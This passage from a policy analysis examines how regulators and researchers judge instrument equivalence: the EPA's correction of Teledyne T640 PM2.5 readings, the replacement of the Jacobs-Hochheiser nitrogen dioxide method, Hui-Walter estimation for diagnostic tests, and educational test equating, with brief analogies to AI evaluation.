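The EPA's goal is a bias within 10 percent in either direction. The original T640 missed it on both measures, and the corrected one meets it on both, though barely on one. The two columns come from different sites and days, so their figures are not exactly consistent. If state samplers read 6 percent below the audits and the T640 read 25.4 percent above the state samplers, the T640 should have read about 18 percent above the audits, but the measured difference was 10.8 percent.

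Khan and colleagues found a similar bias in data from 2019 to 2022, before the correction. In a sample of 140 T640s, the mean bias was 29 percent, and the typical monitor's readings averaged 1.20 times those of the reference. All three researchers work for the National Council for Air and Stream Improvement, a research body for the forest products industry, whose mills must meet PM2.5 rules. That is a reason to check their result, but it is close to the EPA's own figures for the T640.

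The study's broader claim about equivalent monitors is weaker. According to the abstract on NCASI's *Journal Articles* page, these monitors read 22 percent high on average and could overstate design values by 13 to 21 percent. That average includes the T640s, and a few extreme cases raise the average for beta monitors, which had a mean bias of 12 percent and a median of 5 percent. For the Met One models, the median was below 1 percent.

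### What the correction does

The formula works on hourly readings and depends on the outdoor temperature. Georgia EPD (2026), the state's environmental agency, set it out in a letter to the EPA:

| Temperature | Raw reading (µg/m³) | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C or below | up to 10 | raw × 0.813233 |
| 20 °C or below | above 10 | raw − 1.861 |
| above 20 °C | up to 5 | raw × 0.813233 |
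| above 20 °C | above 5 | raw − 0.925 |

The formula removes almost 19 percent of the reading in clean air, but in dirtier air it subtracts a fixed amount, which is a smaller share of higher readings. At 15 °C, a raw reading of 40 becomes 38.1, a cut of less than 5 percent. Georgia prefers to multiply every reading by 0.813233, which would give 32.5. If Georgia's figure is right, the official correction leaves this reading 17 percent too high.

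The choice of correction can also matter near the legal limit. A monitor that read a steady 11 µg/m³ in cool weather would report 9.1 after the official correction, just above the annual limit of 9.0. Georgia's factor would give 8.9, just below it. In warm weather, the official correction would change the same reading to 10.1.

Georgia also objects to the temperature rule. Heat makes some particle material evaporate from the reference filter, so the state expects a wider gap between the instruments in warm weather, but the formula subtracts more in cold weather. The EPA (2024) replies in its *Summary of and Responses to Public Comments* that national data show a larger bias below 20 °C, though neither side has explained why.

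The shape of the error also helps explain how the T640 could have passed the Part 53 field test, though this is partly guesswork. In cool weather the formula subtracts 1.861, almost exactly the largest offset (1.85 µg/m³) that Part 53 allows a monitor with a slope of 1.00. A monitor with that offset could pass and still read 21 percent too high at 9 µg/m³. But if the error grows in proportion to the concentration, as Georgia maintains, the slope would be around 1.2, above the limit of 1.10. In that case the approval tests must have differed from ordinary use, perhaps in the weather, the type of particles or how carefully testers ran the reference samplers.

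To test the correction nationally, Georgia compared corrected T640 readings with reference readings from 2018 to 2023, using 68,096 pairs of daily values from 217 sites. The average bias was 6.4 percent, and the bias exceeded 10 percent at 68 sites (31 percent of the total). The NR3 Coalition reports that the T640 averaged 7.9 µg/m³ too high at the worst site, a bias of 58 percent. Other states also found biases of 10 to 22 percent at three sites in Oklahoma, 8 to 37 percent at six in Texas, and 22 percent at one in West Virginia.

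The EPA's own numbers largely match Georgia's. Hanley puts the average at about 6 percent and counts 106 of 145 T640 sites (73 percent), apparently after correction, as within 10 percent of the reference. The BAM 1020, a widely used beta monitor, was within 10 percent at 57 of 77 sites (74 percent). The correction therefore made the typical T640 about as accurate as the BAM 1020, but left some sites with errors that could change a legal decision.

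Georgia's single factor, 0.813, seems to do better at most sites. On the state's map, only a few sites still read more than 10 percent high with it. Khan and colleagues report that the middle half of their T640s read 1.15 to 1.25 times the reference, and multiplying by 0.813 brings these ratios to between 0.93 and 1.02. But the extremes were 0.91 and 1.70, which would become 0.74 and 1.38, so any single national factor will be badly wrong at some sites.

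Georgia has also tried to fix the instrument itself. From January to July 2025 it ran two T640s and a reference sampler at a site in Macon. One T640 dried its air to the required 35 percent humidity and read 14.6 percent high. The other used a setting of 5 percent and read 15.0 percent low. A straight line between these results reaches zero bias at about 20 percent humidity, and Georgia tried that setting next. Early results showed a smaller bias. Georgia has since changed the setting to 10 or 20 percent at seven other sites.

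These experiments suggest that humidity control accounts for much of the error, but not that 20 percent is the right setting everywhere. Drying the air may only offset a separate error in measuring particle size. If so, the best setting will vary with the local air. Georgia judged that two of its sites needed 10 percent rather than 20, which fits this explanation.

### The secret formula and the request for correction

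In February 2024, the EPA gave the public 30 days to comment on correcting seven years of official data. It did not publish the correction formula, which Teledyne had claimed as confidential business information. Even supporters of the correction complained about the secrecy, and Georgia objected to a "secret 'black box' algorithm".

Teledyne gave up its claim, and the EPA released the formula on May 13, 2024, about two months after comments closed. The corrected data were in the database by that day. Georgia tried to reproduce the EPA's results and wrote on May 28 that it had found rounding errors, wrong handling of values at the cut-off points and other miscalculations. Some of the EPA's corrected readings differed from Georgia's by up to 1 µg/m³. Publishing the formula let Georgia find these mistakes in about two weeks, and an earlier release might have let it find them before they entered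 the official record.

The EPA defended the correction in its response to the 25 comments, saying that the formula came from tens of thousands of daily comparisons and improved the data at far more sites than before. It also saw no legal obstacle, because no rule forbids correcting data that a state has already certified, and anyone affected could object when the agency used the data in a later decision. The agency admitted that the correction "may be overdue".

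The dispute continued in January 2026, when the NR3 Coalition filed a request under the Information Quality Act, which lets people ask federal agencies to correct published information. The coalition asked the EPA to stop using T640 data in decisions that impose costs, to commission an independent review with tests in smoke, and to have outside scientists check any new correction. It also wanted the EPA to test future monitors independently before approving them and to re-examine those already approved.

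The coalition's members save money when official readings are lower, and the coalition supported the retroactive correction in *Comments of the NAAQS Regulatory Review & Rulemaking Coalition* (2024), with reservations about technical points. But much of its evidence comes from state agencies, which have less to gain from a low reading and have backed its main complaint. In a letter of March 2026, AAPCA wrote that EPA approval is "generally the sole assurance of comparable performance" that agencies have when they choose an instrument. AAPCA also said that some agencies were throwing out T640 data and switching to other monitors, and that it had heard nothing from Teledyne about further work on the bias. Georgia EPD wrote in April to support the coalition's recommendations.

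The EPA does not appear to have answered the request. Its web page for the request, *RFC 26002* (2026), listed no reply as of March 16, and the EPA's *Third Party Correspondence to RFC #26002* (2026) listed only Georgia's letter and attachments as of April 27. The T640 is still an approved method "with or without" the correction in the EPA's July 28 list, so an agency could turn the correction off and the monitor would still legally count as equivalent.

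### Should a monitor copy the reference's errors?

State reference samplers read 6 percent below the EPA's audit samplers. Both have the same legal standing as reference samplers, so it isn't obvious which one an equivalent monitor should match. Georgia EPD concedes that the audits have fewer biases but argues for matching the states' samplers, because most of the health studies behind the standard used readings from state networks. If those readings were 10 percent too low, the studies would have linked harm to concentrations 10 percent too low, and the EPA would have set the limit too low by the same proportion. A perfectly accurate monitor would then make areas look worse than the EPA intended.

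In an area where an audit sampler would average 9.3 µg/m³, a state sampler that read 6 percent lower would report 8.7, and the area would comply. A T640 adjusted to match the audits would report 9.3 and show a violation. Adjusting the T640 to match the state samplers also gives two areas with the same air the same result, whichever instrument they use.

In practice, the EPA has accepted much of this. Teledyne fitted its formula to the states' samplers, and the recalculated T640 data are about 5 percent below the audits, almost as low as the state samplers. The agency also said in its response that most of the health studies predate the T640. So Georgia and the EPA disagree more about how well the correction meets the target than about what the target should be. When commenters said some reference samplers read too low, the EPA called this "beyond the scope" of the correction and pointed them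 to the procedure for changing the reference method.

However, this argument holds only if the samplers were as far off when researchers collected the health data as they are now, which a comparison from 2021 to 2023 cannot show. If the older samplers read accurately, matching monitors to today's samplers would make the standard more lenient. The limit is also less closely tied to the studies than Georgia's arithmetic implies, because the head of the EPA chooses a level from a range and adds a margin of safety.

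The health studies drew on many networks, so at most they support matching the average error across those networks, not the errors of one state's samplers. An agency that lost particles by handling filters badly, for example, would get low readings and could then adjust its T640s down to match. Hanley has the most confidence in monitors that agree with both the state samplers and the audits, which is a sensible safeguard against this.

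Georgia's reasoning could apply to AI evaluation if a regulator had set a danger threshold using a particular test's results. A replacement test would then need to reproduce the old test's scores, including its known errors, or the regulator would have to move the threshold. If no threshold was based on the old test, this reason for reproducing its errors doesn't apply.

### Finding a bias and having to act on it

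Two changes to the rules might have shortened the delay. The EPA adopted one in March 2024, but having it in 2017 would probably have changed little. According to the EPA's slide presentation *PM NAAQS Technical and Monitoring Final Rule*, valid data from state, local and tribal networks "may be used to improve" the performance of approved monitors. This lets a manufacturer calibrate against years of readings from many places, instead of a few 23-day campaigns. However, the rule does not require manufacturers to do this, and Teledyne had already used network data for its 2023 correction under the older rules.

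European law makes correction a condition of using the method. The EU's 2008 air quality directive, which a newer one replaces on December 12, 2026, lets a country use a particle monitor that has a "consistent relationship" to the reference method, but the country must correct the readings to match. European guidance allows an uncertainty of 25 percent near the legal limit and counts bias towards it. In simplified form:

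uncertainty = 2 × √(scatter² + bias²)

A bias of 20 percent gives an uncertainty of at least 40 percent, so the original T640 would have failed until someone corrected it. Teledyne's correction left an average bias of 6.4 percent, which gives an uncertainty of about 13 percent before adding scatter, so a typical site would pass. A site with a bias above 12.5 percent would still fail.

The European standard for automatic particle monitors also requires operators to keep running reference filter samplers at some of their sites, and at more sites if the method is less certain. These checks could miss a problem that affects only a few places, such as towns with heavy wood smoke. They also cost money, and avoiding filter samplers is one of the main reasons to buy a continuous monitor.

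The European approach would probably have led to a correction within the first year or two. It would not have detected the bias much sooner, because American agencies reported it soon after they began using the T640 in 2017, but no US rule forced anyone to respond to those measurements. States certify their readings annually with the help of an automated report. Under the *Guidance on AMP600 and the 2025 Data Certification Process* (2026), that report still shows the bias found by federal audits but no longer flags it for data from 2020 to 2025.

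Georgia now uses filter samplers as the official instruments at almost all of its T640 sites and keeps the T640s as secondary monitors, which goes further than the European rules require.

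## Reference methods that failed or were replaced

Georgia and the EPA argued about how closely the T640 should follow the reference samplers, but a reference method can itself be wrong. In 1971 the EPA set a limit for nitrogen dioxide and prescribed a measurement method that proved unreliable. The agency took more than five years to replace the method and never changed the limit.

### The Jacobs-Hochheiser method

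Nitrogen dioxide comes mainly from burning fuel. EPA's *National Primary and Secondary Ambient Air Quality Standards* (1971) limited its annual average to 100 µg/m³, or about 0.05 parts per million (ppm). The reference method was a version of one that the chemists Jacobs and Hochheiser had published in 1958. A pump bubbles air through a sodium hydroxide solution for 24 hours, and the solution traps some of the nitrogen dioxide as nitrite. A technician adds chemicals that turn the nitrite into a dye, measures how strongly the dye absorbs light, and calculates:

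concentration = nitrogen dioxide found in solution ÷ (0.35 × volume of air sampled)

The 0.35 accounts for the solution catching only part of the gas. Chemists had measured an average efficiency of 35 percent in test air containing 140 and 200 µg/m³, in a study that was still "in preparation". Both concentrations were well above the new limit, but the EPA applied the same figure across the method's whole range, from 20 to 740 µg/m³. Repeated measurements varied by 14.4 percent at the lower concentration and 21.5 percent at the higher one. The rule's only statement on accuracy is "No accuracy data are available."

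The collection efficiency turned out to vary with the concentration. If the solution catches 50 percent of the gas in a town with 70 µg/m³ and 25 percent in a town with 140 µg/m³, the method gives 100 µg/m³ for both. Nitric oxide, which engines emit along with nitrogen dioxide, could also distort the result, but the rule dealt only with interference from sulfur dioxide.

Routine calibration would not have exposed the varying efficiency. Laboratories calibrated the method by adding known amounts of nitrite to the absorbing solution, which tested the colour measurement but not how well the solution absorbed the gas. Two laboratories could calibrate correctly and agree with each other, yet both be wrong. Detecting the problem required passing air with several known concentrations of nitrogen dioxide through the whole apparatus.

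Chemists can check the nitrogen dioxide reference method for errors because nitrogen dioxide, unlike PM2.5, is a single compound whose true concentration they can establish in other ways. They can do this even though the 1971 standard tied the legal concentration to the reference method.

The EPA had reasons not to wait for a better method. States had nine months to submit plans for meeting the new limits, and they needed some way to measure the gas. The agency argued that gaps in the health evidence "cannot justify failure to take action based on knowledge presently available". The same argument could apply to gaps in the measurement evidence, but a rule based on a doubtful method should make the method easy to change later.

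### Certification without a trusted reference

When the EPA created its certification scheme in February 1975, the Jacobs-Hochheiser method was still the reference method for nitrogen dioxide in its regulations. The agency said in the Federal Register that it had left nitrogen dioxide out of the scheme because of "technical problems" with the method. Manufacturers therefore could not have nitrogen dioxide monitors certified as equivalent.

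This was probably the right decision. Matching the Jacobs-Hochheiser readings would have shown only that a monitor had the same errors, and an accurate monitor might have failed the comparison. The decision also meant that no approvals depended on the faulty method when the EPA replaced it.

Meanwhile, states could measure nitrogen dioxide without a reference or equivalent method. The EPA referred them to guidelines for checking the performance of automatic monitors. Such checks can show that an instrument is steady and responds quickly, but they don't make its readings comparable with those of a different type of instrument in another state.

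The scheme covered only three of the six pollutants that had standards at the time: sulfur dioxide, carbon monoxide and photochemical oxidants, the group of smog gases that includes ozone. The EPA left out hydrocarbons because their reference method had technical problems too. It left out airborne particles because there was "no agreed upon reference or standard suspended particulate", meaning no standard particles that everyone could test their instruments on. The agency later certified particle monitors by comparing them with filter samplers. So the EPA could certify monitors without a reference material, but it had to accept agreement with a specified procedure as the test.

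The EPA also gave states time to replace monitors they already owned. Many agencies estimated that testing or replacing their monitors would take two to five years, if they could find the money. For the three pollutants in the scheme, the EPA allowed five years to replace uncertified automatic monitors and six months to replace manual methods, which cost little to change. Agencies could also keep using automatic monitors bought during the first year until the five years ended. The EPA described this as a compromise between getting comparable data quickly and avoiding disruption to the states' programmes.

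### Chemiluminescence

Chemists had several possible replacements for the Jacobs-Hochheiser method, and in 1975 the EPA published a comparison of methods on outdoor air. One candidate still involved bubbling air through a solution, but with sodium arsenite added. The EPA instead chose chemiluminescence, in which an instrument measures the light from a chemical reaction. It adopted this method on December 1, 1976, in *Nitrogen dioxide measurement principle and calibration procedure*. A companion rule published the same day covered reference and equivalent methods for nitrogen dioxide.

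The instrument measures nitrogen dioxide indirectly. Nitric oxide gives off light when it reacts with ozone, so the instrument first measures the nitric oxide in the air. It then passes air through a converter that turns nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide, and measures the total:

nitrogen dioxide = total after conversion − nitric oxide before conversion

One calibration procedure in EPA's *Measurement Principle and Calibration Procedure for the Measurement of Nitrogen Dioxide* uses a related reaction to make a known amount of the gas. The operator adds ozone to a known concentration of nitric oxide, turning some of it into an equal amount of nitrogen dioxide. If the nitric oxide falls from 0.50 to 0.40 ppm, the mixture contains 0.10 ppm of nitrogen dioxide. An instrument whose converter is only 90 percent efficient will report 0.09 ppm, so the operator can see the fault. The Jacobs-Hochheiser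 calibration had no comparable check on the step that failed.

Chemiluminescence can read too high because the converter also acts on other nitrogen compounds, such as peroxyacetyl nitrate, a component of smog, and the instrument then counts them as nitrogen dioxide. The method the EPA replaced with it had an error that depended on the nitrogen dioxide concentration itself. With chemiluminescence, operators can at least anticipate the error from what else is in the air.

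The EPA also changed what it meant by a reference method. In 1971 it prescribed a laboratory procedure, but the 1976 rule specified a measurement principle and a way to calibrate it. Any manufacturer could build an instrument on that principle and apply to have it designated as a reference method. The EPA still accepted wet chemistry, and in December 1977 it designated the manual TGS-ANSA method, which collects the gas in a different solution, as equivalent.

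### What happened to the limit and the old data

The measurement problem also weakened the evidence for the limit. According to EPA's *Proposed Reaffirmation of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Nitrogen Dioxide* (1984), the agency had based the 1971 limit largely on studies in Chattanooga, Tennessee, that reported respiratory effects in children. After re-examining the studies, EPA concluded that they gave only "limited evidence" of harm, especially because of doubts about how accurately the researchers had measured nitrogen dioxide. The researchers had apparently used the Jacobs-Hochheiser method.

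The EPA kept the nitrogen dioxide limit at 100 µg/m³ after the official monitors became more accurate, and defended it with other evidence. Georgia's reasoning about the T640 implies that the EPA should have adjusted the limit, but there was no single factor to apply because the earlier monitors' error changed with the concentration. EPA's *Retention of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Nitrogen Dioxide* (1985) made the decision final. EPA's *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Nitrogen Dioxide* (2010) added a separate one-hour limit of 100 parts per billion.

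The other evidence did not point to 100 µg/m³ in particular. In the 1984 review, healthy adults had more difficulty moving air through their lungs after two hours at 2.5 ppm, almost 50 times the annual limit. Studies of homes with gas stoves suggested more respiratory illness in young children, but the EPA could not say what level of exposure was responsible. It found no clear threshold for harm and called the choice of a limit a "public health policy judgment". Keeping the old limit was also relatively easy, because more than 95 percent of 186 urban areas were already below it between 1977 and 1979. Their mean was 0.029 ppm, a little over half the limit.

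The old Jacobs-Hochheiser readings were harder to correct than the T640 data, which the EPA could correct because states had run reference samplers beside many of the monitors. Correcting the old readings would require knowing the method's efficiency at each concentration and how much nitric oxide was in the air for each sample. Even a perfect efficiency curve would not help if two different concentrations gave the same reading, as in the example of the two towns. The urban averages that the EPA cited in 1984 begin in 1977, the first year after it replaced the old method, though it may have chosen them only because they were recent.

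### A new scale for ozone

Changing a calibration procedure can have as much effect as changing the instrument. EPA (1978) proposed a new way to calibrate ozone monitors, and EPA (1979) adopted it the following February, together with a revised air quality standard. The old procedure measured the ozone in the calibration gas by its reaction with potassium iodide in solution, and the new one measured it by how much ultraviolet light it absorbed. The reference instruments continued to use the light from ozone's reaction with ethylene. NARSTO's *Measurement Methods Compendium*, a guide from the late 1990s, still lists this as the reference method.

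A collocated comparison cannot detect a calibration error that both instruments share. If the calibration procedure overstates the ozone in the calibration gas by 5 percent, the reference and candidate monitors will both read 5 percent high, and the candidate will pass. Changing the procedure later shifts the readings of every newly calibrated monitor, whether reference or equivalent. A record that spans the change can show a jump in ozone even though the air has stayed the same.

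### Section 53.16

The EPA had no formal procedure for replacing a reference method when it created Part 53 in 1975, but it proposed one the same day. That proposal became section 53.16, which is still in force according to the eCFR. Under this section, the agency will ordinarily replace a reference method only if the new method is "substantially superior". It must also weigh the benefits for air quality regulation against the cost to state and local agencies and the disruption to their monitoring.

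Anyone applying for approval of a method can ask the EPA to make it the basis of a new reference method, but must supply evidence that it is superior. The EPA has 120 days to propose the change, reject the request, or call for more information or tests. If it proposes the change, it publishes the proposal and takes public comments. If it rejects the request, it still decides whether the method qualifies as a reference or equivalent method under the existing rules.

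When the EPA adopts a new reference method, it cancels every equivalent designation based on the old one and sets a period for agencies to replace their instruments. Manufacturers do not get the 60 days' notice and possible hearing that they would get in an ordinary cancellation. This makes sense because the EPA is not accusing them of selling bad instruments. Their monitors passed a comparison with the old reference, which does not show that they agree with the new one. The section of the rules that covers this does not provide for converting old approvals into new ones, so manufacturers would presumably have to apply again.

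Manufacturers would lose their approvals if the reference were replaced, so they have a reason to watch for rival methods that might replace it. In 1975 the EPA saw this as an advantage, since a company whose improved method became the new reference would gain a lead over its competitors. But a reference becomes harder to replace as more monitors are approved against it. Hanley's figures imply that states had about 890 continuous equivalent monitors for PM2.5 in 2023. A new PM2.5 reference would end the approval of all of them, and the EPA would have to count that disruption as a reason to keep the current filter-based method.

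The "substantially superior" test is also easier to apply to a gas than to PM2.5. A chemist can show that one nitrogen dioxide method is more accurate than another by testing both on the same mixture of known concentration. With PM2.5, accuracy means agreement with the filter-based reference method, so no other method can be more accurate. Supporters of a new method would have to argue that it gives more consistent results, costs less or predicts illness better, and section 53.16 doesn't specify how much any of these should count.

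The nitrogen dioxide case suggests that a provisional reference method can still be useful, provided there are rules for replacing it and for handling the approvals based on it. The Jacobs-Hochheiser method allowed the EPA to set a limit and states to begin planning. Replacing it was fairly simple because the agency had not certified other monitors against it. If the certification scheme had existed in 1971, the EPA might have had to withdraw a whole list of approvals for instruments that states were relying on.

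Section 53.16 covers the approvals but does not require the EPA to reconsider the limit when it changes the reference. If a new PM2.5 reference read 5 percent higher than the filter in the same air, the limit of 9.0 µg/m³ would equal about 8.6 on the old scale. Areas between those two figures would start violating the standard with no change in their air. A regulator that adopted a provisional reference test for AI would need a rule for reconsidering its limit as well as one for approvals.

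## Medical and educational tests without a perfect reference

Chemists could show that the Jacobs-Hochheiser method was faulty because they can make air that contains a known amount of nitrogen dioxide. Doctors and educators often have no known value to check a test against. A disease may be detectable only with imperfect tests, and nobody can set a child's reading ability to a known level.

Both fields still have to decide when one test can replace another. Medical researchers can estimate the errors of two imperfect tests by comparing their results, if they make strong assumptions. Education researchers treat two tests as interchangeable only when the tests are nearly identical, and make weaker claims about other pairs.

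### How a better test can look worse

A medical test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition that it detects, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition that it clears. Calculating either requires knowing who has the condition. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard (a method trusted to give the true answer).

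Researchers without a gold standard often compare a new test with an older one. An invented example in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US Food and Drug Administration, shows the danger. It involves 727 people, 51 of whom have the condition:

| New test | Old test | People | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
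| Positive | Positive | 43 | 39 | 4 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Negative | Negative | 666 | 6 | 660 |

The new test detects 44 of the 51 cases, while the old test detects 40, and it gives 4 false alarms instead of 16. But a company that took the old test as the truth would think 56 people had the condition and that the new test had found only 43 of them. It would calculate the new test's sensitivity as 77 percent, when the real figure is 86 percent. The tests disagree about 18 people, and the company would count all 18 as errors by the new test, even though the new test is right about 17 of them.

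The apparent figure also depends on who takes part, even if neither test changes. With a quarter as many healthy people, the old test would give only 4 false alarms, and the new test would match 40 of the old test's 44 positive results, or 91 percent.

Some investigators have tried to fix this by giving a third test to the people on whom the first two disagree, then correcting the old test's results. In the smaller version of the example, with 220 people, this raises overall agreement from 95.9 to 99.5 percent. But nobody retests the 211 people on whom the tests agreed, and both tests are wrong about 7 of them. The FDA points out that even flipping a coin instead of using the third test would raise agreement, because the corrections can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse.

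### The Hui-Walter method

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the errors of both tests without treating either as correct. Their method needs two groups of people with different rates of disease. They applied it to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using data from a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri:

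| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

Each group provides three independent pieces of information, because the shares in its four rows must add up to 100 percent. One group alone would leave five unknowns: the false positive and false negative rates of each test, and the rate of disease. The other group adds three pieces of information but only one unknown, its own rate of disease, which brings the total to six pieces of information and six unknowns.

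The link between them is a set of equations like this one:

share positive on both = disease rate × sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B + (1 − disease rate) × false positive rate of A × false positive rate of B

Solving the equations gives Mantoux a false positive rate of 0.67 percent and a false negative rate of 3.39 percent. The figures for Tine are 1.59 and 3.12 percent. The estimated disease rate is 2.68 percent in the school district and 71.68 percent in the sanatorium. Putting these numbers back into the equation for the school district gives:

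0.0268 × 0.9661 × 0.9688 + 0.9732 × 0.0067 × 0.0159 = 0.0252

Multiplied by 555 people, this comes to 14, the number who tested positive on both.

The equations have as many unknowns as observations, so they can usually reproduce the counts exactly even when the assumptions behind them are false. The match is therefore not evidence that the method worked. The equations also have a second solution, in which the healthy and sick groups are swapped. To rule that out, researchers have to assume that the standard test is better than guessing.

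Hui and Walter therefore looked for an outside check. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory had confirmed by growing the bacteria, the Mantoux test missed 3.0 percent and the Tine test 3.3 percent, close to the estimates. However, these figures came from the same 1962 study as the sanatorium data, and false positives can't be measured in a group where everyone has the disease.

### When the assumptions fail

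The method assumes that, among people with the same true condition, one test's errors are unrelated to the other's. Multiplying the sensitivities is valid only if this is true. Hui and Walter thought the assumption was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their example used two skin tests, for which the assumption is less convincing.

Suppose two tests each miss 20 percent of cases and never give false alarms. If their errors are independent, both will miss 4 percent of cases. If some cases are hard for both tests and both miss 10 percent, the method will estimate each test's sensitivity at 87.5 percent instead of 80. If they miss exactly the same cases, they will always agree, and the method will estimate that both are perfect. Adding a third test with independent errors may not help, because the two tests that share errors can make the third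 look inaccurate.

The method also assumes that each test is equally accurate in both groups. This can fail if the group with more disease also has more severe disease. Suppose 10 percent of one group has mild disease, which each test detects 60 percent of the time, and half of another group has severe disease, which each test detects 90 percent of the time. Even with independent errors and no false alarms, the estimates are badly wrong:

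| Quantity | True value | Hui-Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, mild group | 60% | 92% |
| Sensitivity, severe group | 90% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 2.2% |
| Disease rate, mild group | 10% | 4.2% |
| Disease rate, severe group | 50% | 47% |

The tests often disagree about people with mild disease. The equations include only one sensitivity per test, so they attribute most of these disagreements to false positives.

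Even when the assumptions hold, the method can need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a study of a tuberculosis test for cattle, used simulations to plan a trial and estimated that it would take 50,000 samples to measure a sensitivity of 70 percent to within about 5 points. The second group adds less information the closer its disease rate is to the first group's, and if the two rates are equal, the equations have no unique solution.

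Later researchers extended the method to allow for related errors. But *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of a bacterial disease of pigs, warns that the estimates then depend partly on which model researchers choose. It notes that the World Organisation for Animal Health nevertheless recommends such models for validating and certifying tests. The FDA is warier, because different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different accuracy figures. It recommends reporting results from a range of models.

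### Reporting agreement instead of accuracy

The FDA still lists its 2007 guidance as final, though it is not binding. In it, the agency asks companies to use a reference standard, defined as the best available method, on all, or at least some, of the people in a study. If none exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one from several tests and clinical information. The panel should never use the new test's results, and should preferably construct the standard before anyone collects samples.

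If that is impossible too, the company should report agreement with a named existing test and avoid the words "sensitivity" and "specificity". In the example above, it would report a positive percent agreement of 77 percent (43 of 56) and a negative percent agreement of 99 percent (666 of 671), along with the full table of results. It should not rely on overall agreement alone, because when a condition is rare, two tests can agree about almost everyone just because both give mostly negative results.

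For PM2.5, the EPA can treat agreement with the filter as accuracy because the filter defines the legal quantity. But a disease exists whether or not a test detects it, so the FDA distinguishes agreement from accuracy.

### Equating and linking

Education has a stricter idea of equivalence. A college admissions test has many versions, or forms, and some are slightly harder than others. Equating adjusts the scores for these differences so that, as Kolen (1988) explains, students can expect the same score whichever form they take. The simplest way matches the forms' averages and spreads in comparable groups of students:

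equated score = mean of B + (spread of B ÷ spread of A) × (score on A − mean of A)

If form A has a mean of 46 and a standard deviation of 8, and form B has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 54 on A becomes 60 on B.

The same formula would convert reading scores into mathematics scores, but the result would not show how well anyone does mathematics. For this reason, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) distinguishes between equating alternate forms of one test and linking the scores of distinct tests. Linked scores can be useful for prediction even when they are not interchangeable.

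Two test forms can be equated only if they measure the same construct and the same formula converts scores in every group of test takers. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) uses the second condition to detect tests that cannot be equated. If boys and girls with the same score on one test tend to get different scores on another, no single conversion is fair to both. The EPA similarly tests monitors at four sites to check whether a monitor's relationship to the filter holds in different kinds of air.

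The forms should also be equally reliable, meaning that their scores contain similar amounts of random error. Otherwise, as the National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) explains, a weak student should choose the less reliable form and hope for luck. Take a student whose true score is 55 on a test with a pass mark of 60. The student passes about 16 percent of the time if the random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 31 percent of the time if it is 10 points. Equal reliability therefore matters when people can choose which test to take, although *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* questions whether it is essential to equating and calls it more of a convenience.

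### Why Congress could not have a common scale

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested linking existing state tests instead. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether "an equivalency scale" was possible. According to the council's *Equivalency and Linkage of Educational Tests* (1998), the scale was meant to compare state and commercial tests with one another and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that tracks achievement using samples of students.

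The National Research Council committee reviewed earlier linking studies and the content and uses of existing tests, concentrating on reading at about age nine and mathematics at about age thirteen. It concluded that it was not feasible to put all the tests on a single scale or to report individual students' results on the NAEP scale. It also found that choosing a smaller set of tests would help only if they were very similar.

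One obstacle was that tests with the same subject name covered different skills. One mathematics test might concentrate on multiplication and another on early algebra. Question format also mattered. When researchers scored the multiple-choice and short-answer parts of a 1991 NAEP mathematics test separately, the states' ranking changed, according to the interim findings published by the National Academies.

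Links between tests that worked for state averages were unreliable for ethnic groups and individual students. In North Carolina, researchers could predict the state's average NAEP result from its own test with modest error, but they had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. In a study of four other states, the 95 percent confidence interval for one student's linked score spanned almost two standard deviations. For an average student, that range runs from about the 16th percentile to the 84th.

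The links also did not last, because scores in Kentucky and North Carolina rose faster on the state tests than on NAEP. The National Research Council attributed this to teaching that increasingly matched the state tests, which had consequences for schools, while NAEP had almost none. Converting state scores to NAEP scores with a formula from the first year would therefore overstate NAEP performance in later years.

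In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight reading tests by giving pairs of them to 21 groups of about 5,000 students, at a cost of more than $1 million. The tests were alike enough for the results to be reasonably accurate, but the relationships between them differed by racial group, and several tests had changed by the time the study came out. California considered a similar scheme in 1996 but gave up after publishers submitted more than 40 tests, which would have taken at least 780 pairwise comparisons.

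### What linked scores can support

Later researchers had more success with a less ambitious goal. In *Linking U.S. School District Test Score Distributions to a Common Scale*, Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2016) estimated average achievement in school districts across the country. They used each state's NAEP results to convert its own test scores to the national scale, then checked the estimates against results from districts where students had also taken NAEP or another common test.

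The estimates typically differed from actual NAEP averages by about a tenth of a standard deviation in a single year or grade. Averaged over years and grades, they correlated at least 0.97 with NAEP and 0.93 with the other test. Reardon and colleagues considered the estimates accurate enough for research on national differences between districts, but not for fine rankings of districts in different states.

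Some measurement experts doubted the method. Moses and Dorans (2020) objected that it pieced together a "patchwork" of data from tests of different constructs. Davison (2021), in *Commentary on "Validation Methods for Aggregate-Level Test Scale Linking"*, thought the evidence might support it only over a limited range of ability. The method also proved less reliable for measuring growth than for measuring levels of achievement. NWEA's *The SEDA measures of district educational opportunities via a common assessment* (2019) found that the linked scores rose steadily from grade 3 to grade 8, while scores on NWEA's own test levelled off. The rise was steady partly because the researchers who linked the scores had used a straight line to fill in grades without NAEP data.

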